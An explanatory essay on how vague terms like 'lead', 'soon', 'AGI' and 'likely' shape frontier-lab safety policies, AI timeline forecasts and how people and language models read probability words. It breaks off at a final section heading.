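The leading labs have written policies on when a model is too dangerous to develop or release without stronger safeguards. Some obligations in these policies depend on what competitors have, so the meaning of a word like "lead" can affect whether a company delays a model.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic's current policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes a commitment that applies when the company has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

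A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's research staff at competitive costs, or if AI progress has become twice as fast for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Twice as fast means two years of normal progress in one, so if a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind AI by 9, a year at that speed would multiply them by about 81.

Even this definition leaves room for judgement. When Anthropic revised it in July, the company said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

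The policy doesn't define "soon" or "significant lead". If Anthropic had a highly capable model and expected its nearest rival to have one in four months, the policy wouldn't settle whether that is "soon". The estimate would also be a forecast about models Anthropic cannot see, and the company acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether the commitment applies.

The burden of proof is also uneven. The commitment starts only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" about its rivals, but it ends once Anthropic stops believing it has a lead. A company that is unsure about its rivals is therefore free to carry on. Such uncertainty may be common, since the best released models from OpenAI and Anthropic were only about two ECI points apart in the autumn, which is less than two months of progress.

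Anthropic has an argument for restricting itself only when it leads. Before February 2026, its policy required safeguards regardless of what other developers did. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the main reason for the change as a collective action problem: if a careful lab slows down and others do not, the less careful ones take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also says that it may pause in cases the policy does not cover.

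#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers the opposite situation, in which a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements in that area. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

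Confirmation would be easiest for an open-weight model, because OpenAI could download it and test whether its safeguards can be removed. For a model that a rival hasn't released, OpenAI might have only rumours or the rival's own statements. The framework applies to systems that a rival develops or releases, but the shorter description in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions only releases. OpenAI doesn't specify what evidence would be rigorous enough for either kind of model.

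The promise to stay "more protective" is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could easily be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. The main constraint therefore has to be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI also judges whether that condition is met. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, so all of this may change.

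#### Google DeepMind

Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026), Google may consider what models already available to the public can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are "similarly capable and have few mitigations", its own release probably adds little risk.

Outsiders can check this comparison more easily than Anthropic's because it involves only released models, but they would still need to know what "similarly capable" means. In July, Kimi K3 was less than six months behind the best US models on the ECI, which many people would call similar. But it fell far short of those models in the simulated network attack that British and American evaluators ran that month. The simulated attack is the relevant comparison for a decision about hacking, where treating K3 as an equal would be a mistake. Google acknowledges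 that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

All three policies are strictest when the company is ahead, or at least when nobody else has released something as dangerous. A lab that wants to launch a product therefore has a commercial reason to judge that its lead is small and its rivals' models are similar, and vague wording makes that easier. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, criticises company frameworks because they "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and independent audits.

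### The case for a loose word

The best argument for leaving "frontier" loose is that the leading group changes quickly. The top two models on the ECI changed twice during the autumn of 2026. A regulation that listed September's frontier models by name would have been out of date within weeks, whereas "the frontier" kept referring to roughly the right models. Anthropic similarly stopped fixing the safeguards for future models in advance because it found such lists "overly rigid".

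Lists of names go out of date, but a rule can cover new models as they are released. With a rule such as "every released model within 3 points of the highest ECI score on that day", two readers with the same data will pick out the same models. However, this rule depends on one index, whose scores Epoch AI revises and which developers could learn to optimize for. In ordinary conversation, "frontier" is usually good enough without a definition, because it rarely matters whether the fifth-best model counts.

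For laws and safety policies, the EU's approach seems better than either a number alone or a vague term. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more computing power than a set threshold is only presumed to belong in the "systemic risk" class. Its developer can argue that it doesn't belong there, and the European Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold. The threshold settles most cases with little effort, and the looser definition can cover efficient models that the threshold misses.

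## What AI timelines leave undefined: "soon", "AGI" and "as early as"

Anthropic's commitment to slow down when it leads depends on whether a rival will "soon" have a comparable model, and public forecasts about AI are often just as vague. A complete forecast gives an event, a date, a probability and any condition it depends on, such as "if progress continues". Most forecasts that reach the news leave out at least one of these. The table lists these parts for some forecasts that company leaders made in late 2024 and 2025, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

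| Speaker | Event | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | none ("will") | none |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI more intelligent than any single human | end of 2025 | none ("will") | none |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | 2030 | "100%" | none |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | end of Donald Trump's presidency | "probably" | none |

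The four forecasts are each about a different event, though all suggest that something big is close. The deadline in Musk's forecast about a single human passed at the end of 2025, but he named no test, so nobody can settle whether he was right.

### Two surveys and two events

Two surveys from 2026 seem to contradict each other. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that on a standing panel, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record at predicting world events) in 2047. Yet *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the Anthropic staff who responded to a company poll, and 39 percent of US adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

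The panel's AGI is a system on sale that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in the job. It may cost at most five times as much to run as the human labour. The panellists estimated when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it arrives.

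A Nobel-level discovery needs success in only one field, so a system that made one might still be bad at accounting. Nobel laureates are far above the 90th percentile of their professions, so a system could also satisfy the panel's definition without making such a discovery. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the Anthropic study, explains that the question was about what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone used it.

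The numbers also measure different things. The 91 percent is a share of people and gives little information about how sure each of them was. If every employee thought the chance was 55 percent and therefore answered yes, the result would be 100 percent. The 39 percent leaves out people who chose "don't know", who made up 12 to 21 percent of the public sample depending on the question. If they are included, 31 to 34 percent of the adults asked expected the discovery by 2030. Staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip a question.

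The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the midpoint only if that happens. Treating the median answers as one person's forecast, the chance by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. By the same calculation, the chance by 2065, the published 75 percent point, is 60 percent, so the chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. The institute's own heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", omits this condition.

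The same question can refer to a different event for each person who answers it. Sacher and colleagues found that over half of Anthropic staff, but only 5 percent of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their own current work by 2030. Part of that gap must come from differences between their jobs, since a programmer and a nurse who both expect AI to reach that threshold are predicting very different things.

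### "All tasks" and "all occupations"

The wording of a question can change a forecast. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked some when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

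Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The occupations date should therefore be no later than the tasks date, but it was 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in the 2016 survey and 104 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They note that only the tasks question told people to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". The occupations question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and after a request to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about the job hardest to automate may have made full automation seem further away.

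The answer format also affected the forecasts. Some respondents received probabilities (10, 50 and 90 percent) and supplied the years. Others received years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. For the tasks question, the 50 percent point was 17 years away (2040) in the first format and 34 years away (2057) in the second.

The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2027. Yet the median respondent gave AI a 5 percent chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. No one could consistently hold both views, but the figures come from different groups, and the 10 percent is an average, which a minority with very short timelines can pull up.

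Later surveys used still other wordings. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a 2025 report on expert forecasts, includes a series from the forecasting platform Metaculus, whose users predicted in January 2022 that the first general AI system would arrive in 2055 and in June 2025 that it would arrive in 2033.

| Survey and event | Physical work counts | Cost limit | 50 percent date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers 2023, all tasks | yes | cheaper than humans | 2047 |
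| AI researchers 2023, all occupations | yes | cheaper than humans | 2116 |
| Metaculus 2025, first general AI system | yes, one robotics test | none | 2033 |
| Expert panel 2026, AGI | no | up to 5 times human cost | 2050, if before 2100 |

The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an earlier date than the 2026 panel, even though they were asked about a harder event and AI progressed quickly in the two and a half years between the surveys. This difference does not show that experts became more sceptical. Comparing the same people's answers to the same question is a better guide to how opinion has moved, and the panel answered an identical question about AI's impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected impact rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, on a ten-level scale devised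 by the statistician Nate Silver.

### "Soon" and "a few thousand days"

"Soon" gives no date, and listeners probably take it to mean a longer or shorter time depending on the event, as people in experiments did with "recently". Altman was slightly more specific in September 2024, when he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days".

In September 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days", which sounds closer than the same span given in years. If "a few" means 2 to 5, the range is 5.5 to 13.7 years, or March 2030 to June 2038. The average reading of "a few" in an experiment with dented laptops was 3.71, which would give late 2034. Altman also wrote that it might take longer, so even the end of the range is not a deadline.

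### "As early as"

"As early as" and "as soon as" give the earliest date in a range but not the latest. For example, according to the November 2026 headline of *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Someone could agree with that whether they put the chance of it arriving in 2027 at 5 percent or 70 percent.

Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a less than 50 percent chance that they would by the end of 2046. A journalist could accurately write that this might happen "as early as 2027", but the phrase leaves out both probabilities. A second writer might shorten it to "researchers expect human-level AI in 2027", which presents a one-in-ten chance as the expected outcome. If 2027 then passes without it, a third could report that the experts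 were wrong.

The date after "as early as" is whichever early date the writer thinks worth mentioning, not a true minimum. AGI might have a 10 percent chance of arriving by then, or a 1 percent chance. The late end of a forecast is usually just as well supported, but writers rarely mention it. Assuming AGI comes this century, the median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 25 percent chance that it would come by 2039 and the same chance that it would come after 2065.

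### The most likely year

A single year in a forecast can be any of several statistics. Take an invented forecaster who, at the end of 2025, spreads her probability for some milestone like this:

| Year | Chance it happens that year | Chance it has happened by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 8% | 12% |
| 2028 | 16% | 28% |
| 2029 | 12% | 40% |
| 2030 | 9% | 49% |
| 2031 | 8% | 57% |
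| 2032 to 2035 | 22% in total | 79% |
| Later or never | 21% | |

- The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028.
- The median is the first year by which the chance reaches 50 percent, here 2031.
- The 10th percentile is the first year by which the chance reaches 10 percent, here 2027.

A forecaster who gives 2028, her most likely year, a 16 percent chance could truthfully say "as early as 2027", "most likely in 2028" or "probably by 2031". Her distribution has a long tail of late dates, so its median is later than its mode, and she would bet against the milestone happening by the end of 2028.

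*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has caused confusion between the most likely year and the median. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the authors' most likely year, but their medians were later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* mentions a median of around 2031 for one of them, Eli Lifland. A scenario has to happen in a particular year, and the most likely one is a sensible choice.

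Readers still took the year for a median. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* said the authors had moved their "median" from 2027 to about 2030. Comparing an old mode with a new median makes a forecast appear to slip even when nobody has changed their mind. The invented forecaster would appear to slip by three years, from 2028 to 2031, if she gave her mode in one interview and her median in the next.

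*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* shows that Lifland and his co-authors Daniel Kokotajlo and Nikola Jurkovic moved their forecasts later during 2025, and that Lifland and Kokotajlo moved theirs earlier again in 2026. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than do without it.

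In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now thought it would likely arrive in 2027. Their main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of their scenario.

The group named 2027 twice, with different meanings. In 2025 it was the most likely of many possible years, and in November 2026 they thought the event would probably happen in 2027. The later claim is much stronger and will be easier to judge when 2027 is over.

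### "If progress continues"

The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", meaning that neither governments nor companies choose to hold AI back. A condition like this can change the probability substantially. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance of some event by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and 10 percent if somebody does, and thinks the chance of a slowdown is 25 percent. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 10, or 47.5 percent, so an event that is likely under her condition is slightly unlikely overall. A reader who thinks a slowdown is more probable than she does, but accepts her other estimates, would get a lower figure.

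Forecasters have long attached conditions to their dates. A 2011 survey asked for dates "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", according to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reissue of a 2016 book chapter. The median answer for human-level machine intelligence was 2050. The expert panel gave the same year in 2026, but it assumed that the event would happen before 2100.

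"If progress continues" is less definite than any of these. It can mean that progress doesn't stop, or that it keeps its present speed. Progress would continue at either the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's capability index or the earlier pace of 6, but a system 28 points above today's best is two years away at the recent pace and more than four and a half years away at the earlier one.

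### Who decides whether it happened

Forecasting platforms deal with undefined events by writing resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether the event has happened. For the first general AI system, Metaculus requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges try to tell it from a human;
- put together a complicated model car from its instructions, using a robot;
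- score at least 75 percent in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, and 90 percent on average;
- solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on its first attempt.

With these rules, two users who disagree about what AGI is can still forecast the same event. But their forecasts are now about a narrower question. Someone who cares about office work may find the model car irrelevant, although requiring it could delay the date by years. Someone else may think the exam and the programming problems are too easy.

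A company may have a system that could pass the two-hour test even if no one has organised it. Metaculus therefore also accepts a credible statement from the developer or a majority vote of a small committee, but these may give different dates, so the rules do not settle every dispute.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel relies only on a vote, so the institute does not have to design a test. But this approach has already caused one misunderstanding. An earlier survey described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the closest to reality. The institute at first presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out why this was wrong.

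Suppose a panellist is certain that progress will land exactly between slow and moderate. She would expect the panel to split, so she would answer 50 percent for each. She has no doubt about what will happen, and her 50 percent is a forecast of how people will classify a borderline case. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thank the institute for correcting its report.

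Forecasts with no rules for judging them are also common. The *State of AI Report 2026*, from the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its list of nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027" and no definition. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will mark it. Benaich does mark his own predictions, which few forecasters do. Of the previous year's ten, he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong, and he checks predictions with several conditions against all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check, so it could be wrong by the panel's definition and right by someone else's.

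"Nobel-level discovery" would cause similar trouble. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reports that some people object to treating the AI as the discoverer when discoveries come from collaboration and a growing set of tools. If people and agents working together produced a future prize-winning result, Anthropic's 91 percent and their critics could both claim to have been right.

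The Forecasting Research Institute avoided most of this problem by asking about AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median expert gave this a 60 percent chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Spread evenly, that is about 4 percent a year. AI solved one in September 2026, a month that probably changed many people's minds about AI and mathematics, as von Hippel (2026) remarks in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*. One early solution does not refute a 60 percent forecast, but it is evidence about the forecast's accuracy, and "AGI 2027" is too vague to be checked against events in this way.

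### What narrow criteria miss

Many people who talk about AGI would say that exact criteria miss the point. They mean a cluster of abilities that go together in people, such as learning an unfamiliar job, noticing one's own mistakes and carrying a project through for months. People could tell gold from brass long before chemists knew about atomic numbers, and a rule based on colour alone would have counted pyrite as gold. A benchmark may similarly count a system as AGI when it lacks some of these abilities.

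Forecasters have run into this problem too. The AI Futures Project used to predict the automation of coding from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to a fully automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers. Epoch AI likewise points out that two people can agree about future benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks reveal little about it. Its example is Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize.

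This is a good argument against treating a benchmark score as the arrival of AGI, but a weaker one for leaving the word undefined, because abilities that go together in people have not arrived together in AI. A mathematician who can solve a Millennium Prize Problem can also load a dishwasher in a strange kitchen. AI has done the mathematics, but the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. Someone who predicted "AGI" meaning all of these abilities now has to say which of them count.

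Forecasters also get quick feedback on narrow questions. In the spring of 2026, the panel forecast the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The median expert expected 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. Within weeks, the panellists could see that their forecast was probably too low, though they could learn little from this about 2050.

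The AI Futures Project's definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher is an attempt to keep the broad idea while specifying when an AI meets it. The test is whether a company would rather keep its AI than its human researchers, so it covers every ability that matters for the work, including those that no benchmark measures. But outsiders cannot see this preference, because a company that would rather keep the AI may never have to choose and may keep its researchers anyway.

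## How people read probability words such as "likely"

Many forecasts state the chance of an event in probability words such as "likely", which leaves readers guessing even when the forecaster has defined the event, the deadline and the judge. In their November update, for example, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Researchers have been asking people to turn such words into percentages since the 1960s. Most of the participants were students, patients or doctors, and the words usually described illnesses or side effects, or had no context at all, so applying the results to AI takes some guesswork.

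### Group averages and individual readers

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies of the words health workers use for risks and pools the results of studies that asked laypeople what percentage each word meant.

| Word | Average reading | Lowest and highest study average | Lowest and highest individual answer |
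|---|---|---|---|
| "unlikely" | 18% | 13% and 27% | 0% and 85% |
| "possible" | 43% | 37% and 62% | not reported |
| "probable" | 70% | 66% and 74% | 20% and 100% |
| "likely" | 72% | 66% and 94% | not reported |
| "very likely" | 84% | 75% and 93% | 20% and 100% |

The average answers come in a sensible order, and those for "probable" and "likely" are almost equal. Individual answers vary much more. At least one person took "unlikely" to mean 85 percent, and at least one took "very likely" to mean 20 percent. Some of these people may have misread the question, but less extreme answers also differ a lot. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which American psychology students gave numbers for "likely" that ranged from 50 to 95 percent.

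Vogel and colleagues pooled 21 studies and found that the average readings of 35 expressions were spread evenly between 7 percent for "impossible" and 95 percent for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50. They cautiously treat the list as a shared vocabulary, whereas Andreadis and colleagues call people's readings "extremely variable". Both can be right, because a group's average can be stable even when its members disagree. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the averages also differed between studies by more than chance would explain.

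People agree more about how to rank probability words than about what numbers they stand for. Vogel and colleagues describe research in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but attached quite different numbers to them. A reader can therefore be fairly confident that "very likely" means a higher probability than "likely", but cannot tell how much higher.

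Expertise doesn't seem to make much difference. In *How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986), physicians, medical students and other medical staff gave almost the same median numbers for 12 expressions. In the 881-person survey in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019), statisticians disagreed widely among themselves, as did the other respondents.

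Ott, in *Words Representing Numeric Probabilities in Medical Writing Are Ambiguous and Misinterpreted*, asked 131 US physicians about 27 words. The most common answer for "unlikely" was 10 percent, but 77 percent of the doctors gave a different number. For "certain" it was 100 percent, and 62 percent gave a different number. Ott concludes that doctors misunderstand such words more than 90 percent of the time, which is too strong. If three doctors answer 70, 75 and 80 percent, at least two of them differ from the most common answer, yet all three understand the word in much the same way. The standard deviations better show how much the doctors disagreed. "Possible" averaged 35 percent with a standard deviation of 23, so answers of 12 percent and 58 percent were each one standard deviation from the average.

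Most of these samples are small. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that more than 5,000 people have taken an online quiz about such phrases, and that he could find no earlier open dataset with many more than a hundred participants. In the notes to the data, *CAPphrase* (2026), he gives "might happen" as an example of a phrase that people read in very different ways. Anyone could take the quiz, so the participants may not be typical, but people still disagreed in this larger sample.

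### The range within one person

People also use the same word for a range of probabilities. Wallsten and Budescu (1995), in *A review of human linguistic probability processing*, describe how psychologists measure this range. A participant sees a wheel of chance with part of it coloured, and rates how well a phrase describes the probability of landing on the colour. Repeating this for many wheels gives a curve, called a membership function, which is 0 where the phrase doesn't fit at all and 1 where it fits perfectly. An invented participant might rate "likely" like this:

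| Chance of landing on the colour | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well "likely" fits | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

One way to reduce the curve to a single number is to average the probabilities, weighting each by its rating. Here that gives (0.2 × 50 + 0.6 × 60 + 1 × 70 + 0.8 × 80 + 0.4 × 90) / 3, or 72 percent. That matches the pooled average for "likely", but this person would also accept the word for 60 or 90 percent.

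Researchers asked people for the lowest and highest probability a phrase could stand for. The typical range was about 10 percentage points wide for "almost certain" and over 50 for "possible". In another experiment, people described the same probability wheels on several occasions. In about half of the cases, one person's descriptions varied more between occasions than descriptions varied between people.

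This seems to conflict with the reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, which suggest that each person interprets these words consistently and that the variation is mainly between people. But both findings can be true, because someone may say "72 percent" every time a researcher asks what "likely" means, and still call a 60 percent chance likely one day and an 85 percent chance likely the next.

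The shape of the curve also varies. Of the curves that Wallsten and Budescu collected for "unlikely", 25 percent fell steadily as the probability rose from zero, and 67 percent had a single peak. For people with a steadily falling curve, "unlikely" describes a 1 percent risk very well. For many of the others, it describes 1 percent less well than 10 or 15 percent, presumably because they would call a 1 percent risk "very unlikely". If a lab describes an accident as "unlikely", some readers could therefore conclude that the risk may well be 1 percent, and others that it is probably larger.

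### How common the event is

Readers interpret a probability word according to how likely they already think the event is. Wallsten and colleagues tested this in 1986 by asking weather forecasters about medical events. The US National Weather Service allows its forecasters to use "chance" for rain only when the probability is 30, 40 or 50 percent, so the word had a defined meaning in their work. When told there was a "chance" that an ankle twisted in a soccer game was sprained rather than broken, which is very common, the forecasters took it to mean, on average, 39 percent. When the "chance" was of a life-threatening reaction to a flu shot, which is rare, they took it to mean 18 percent.

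AI milestones have no agreed base rate. One reader may think of the many failed predictions of human-level AI, and another of how often benchmarks have been beaten earlier than expected. If they behave like the forecasters, they will read different numbers into the same "chance", and the first reader's will be lower. The forecast then changes each reader's mind less than the writer intended, because each interprets the word partly according to what they already believe.

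### How severe the outcome is

The evidence on how severity affects these readings is less consistent. Weber and Hilton (1990) gave people medical scenarios and found that they read the same phrase as a higher probability when the consequences were more severe. But severe illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, and people also read a phrase as a lower probability when the event is rare, so the two effects are hard to separate. Another study found that cancer patients read the words in much the same way whether the words described death or illness after a blood transfusion.

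The pooled results of Andreadis and colleagues are the opposite of Weber and Hilton's, with people reading the same word as a lower probability when the event was severe. They took "rare" to mean a 10 percent chance for severe events and 14 percent for mild ones, and "common" to mean 43 percent and 50 percent. Readers may have assumed that severe side effects happen less often.

A warning that advanced AI could kill everyone describes an extremely severe and unprecedented outcome. Weber and Hilton's result suggests that readers would take "could" to mean a higher probability because the outcome is severe, and the forecasters' answers suggest that they would take it to mean a lower one because it is unprecedented. None of these studies shows which effect would be larger.

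### "Some possibility" and "quite uncertain"

Two phrases can convey the same probability and lead to different decisions. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun, participants advised a patient who was considering a controversial migraine treatment. Nearly all participants recommended it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that it was "quite uncertain" whether it would help. Yet people took both phrases to mean a chance of about 30 to 35 percent. Among participants who saw only a number, 58 percent recommended the treatment.

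Saying there is "some possibility" that a treatment will work draws attention to the reasons it might, while saying it is "quite uncertain" that it will work draws attention to the reasons it might not. Psychologists call this property directionality. "Likely", "possible" and "a small chance" point towards the event, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "not certain" point away from it.

Whether a probability phrase is worded positively or negatively can also affect how readers judge the science behind a claim. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues) found across eight experiments with 4,150 participants that outcomes described as "unlikely" seemed to have less scientific agreement behind them than outcomes with "a small probability". But a scientist who writes "unlikely" may be reporting a firm consensus that the probability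 is low.

AI companies face the same choice when they describe dangerous capabilities. OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which draws attention to the chance that Astra has them. That wording probably prompted more concern than "Astra is unlikely to have critical cyber capabilities" would have, though a company might honestly use either phrase for a probability of 20 percent.

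### Whether people know that others read the words differently

Wallsten and Budescu refer to a possible "illusion of communication", in which two people think they have understood each other because they used the same word. In 1988 research cited by Vogel and colleagues, Brun and Teigen found that most people were unaware that probability words are ambiguous and that others read them differently. In two experiments that Wallsten and Budescu review, listeners took a speaker's words to mean a probability closer to 50 percent than the speaker intended. Readers may similarly take a forecaster's "very likely" to mean 80 percent when the forecaster meant 90.

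People's stated preferences suggest that the illusion is only partial. In a survey of 442 students, 65 percent preferred to express probabilities in words, but 70 percent preferred to receive them as numbers, and about a third had both preferences. Almost nobody wanted to give numbers and receive words. Wallsten and Budescu assume that listeners ask for numbers because they know that people choose words differently. If so, people notice this problem in other people's language but overlook it in their own.

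Listeners seem to be right to ask for numbers. The American College of Surgeons' *Perceptions of treatment risk vary based on how surgeons communicate risk information* (2021) describes a test in which percentages conveyed the risks of appendicitis treatments to laypeople better than words such as "uncommon" or "sometimes".

### Language models as readers and writers

Many people now read probability words in text that a language model has drafted or summarised. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to 11 expressions, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and closely matched people's numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

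The models and people differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The average for people is misleading because one group reads "possible" as close to zero and another reads it as close to 50. The models' average is near the second group's reading.

Models also gave somewhat higher numbers than people for most other words, including "unlikely". Pairs of opposites show how much higher, since the averages for "likely" and "unlikely" would add up to 100 if the two words divided the scale exactly.

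| Pair | Sum for people | Sum for models | Models higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| "very unlikely" and "very likely" | 93 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| "improbable" and "probable" | 84 | 91.3 | 7.3 |
| "unlikely" and "likely" | 85 | 95.7 | 10.7 |

For "unlikely" and "likely", the models were 10.7 points higher in total, or a little over 5 points per word. Petridis and colleagues suspected that the shift was larger for negative words, but they treat this as suggestive because the difference was only about 2 points and disappeared when the models had to explain their answers.

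If a model chooses probability words by the same rule it uses to interpret them, it will call a 23 percent risk "unlikely", and a typical person will take that to mean 18 percent. This five-point gap is small compared with the differences between individual readers. But those differences partly cancel out across many readers, while a gap in a popular model's usage shifts all its readers' estimates in the same direction.

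Petridis and colleagues tested whether models read probability words the same way they write them. They gave each model a random number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word stood for. The second number differed from the first by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and 27 for GPT-5.4 nano. Always answering 50 would have given an average error of 25. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, and once interpreted "impossible" as a 90 percent chance.

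This test resembles what happens when one model turns an analyst's percentage into a word and another model reads the summary. Small models did worst, though they are attractive for summarising documents in bulk because they are cheap. Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same developer, so the flagship models released since GPT-5.5 may do better still. Petridis and colleagues also used only one wording for each question and presented the probability words without context.

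Context is likely to matter when models read probability words. In a 2024 study cited by Petridis and colleagues, Belem and colleagues found that models read the same word as a higher probability when they believed the statement it was attached to. This effect was much larger than in people. A model summarising an AI forecast could therefore strengthen or weaken it depending on the model's own beliefs about AI progress.

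Asking models for percentages instead of words may not solve this. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the confidence expressed in a model's wording matched its accuracy better than the number it stated did. As in Al Baghal's word-list experiment, asking for an exact figure may add error. If the source already contains a percentage, though, the model can copy it.

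### What "likely" in 2027 could mean

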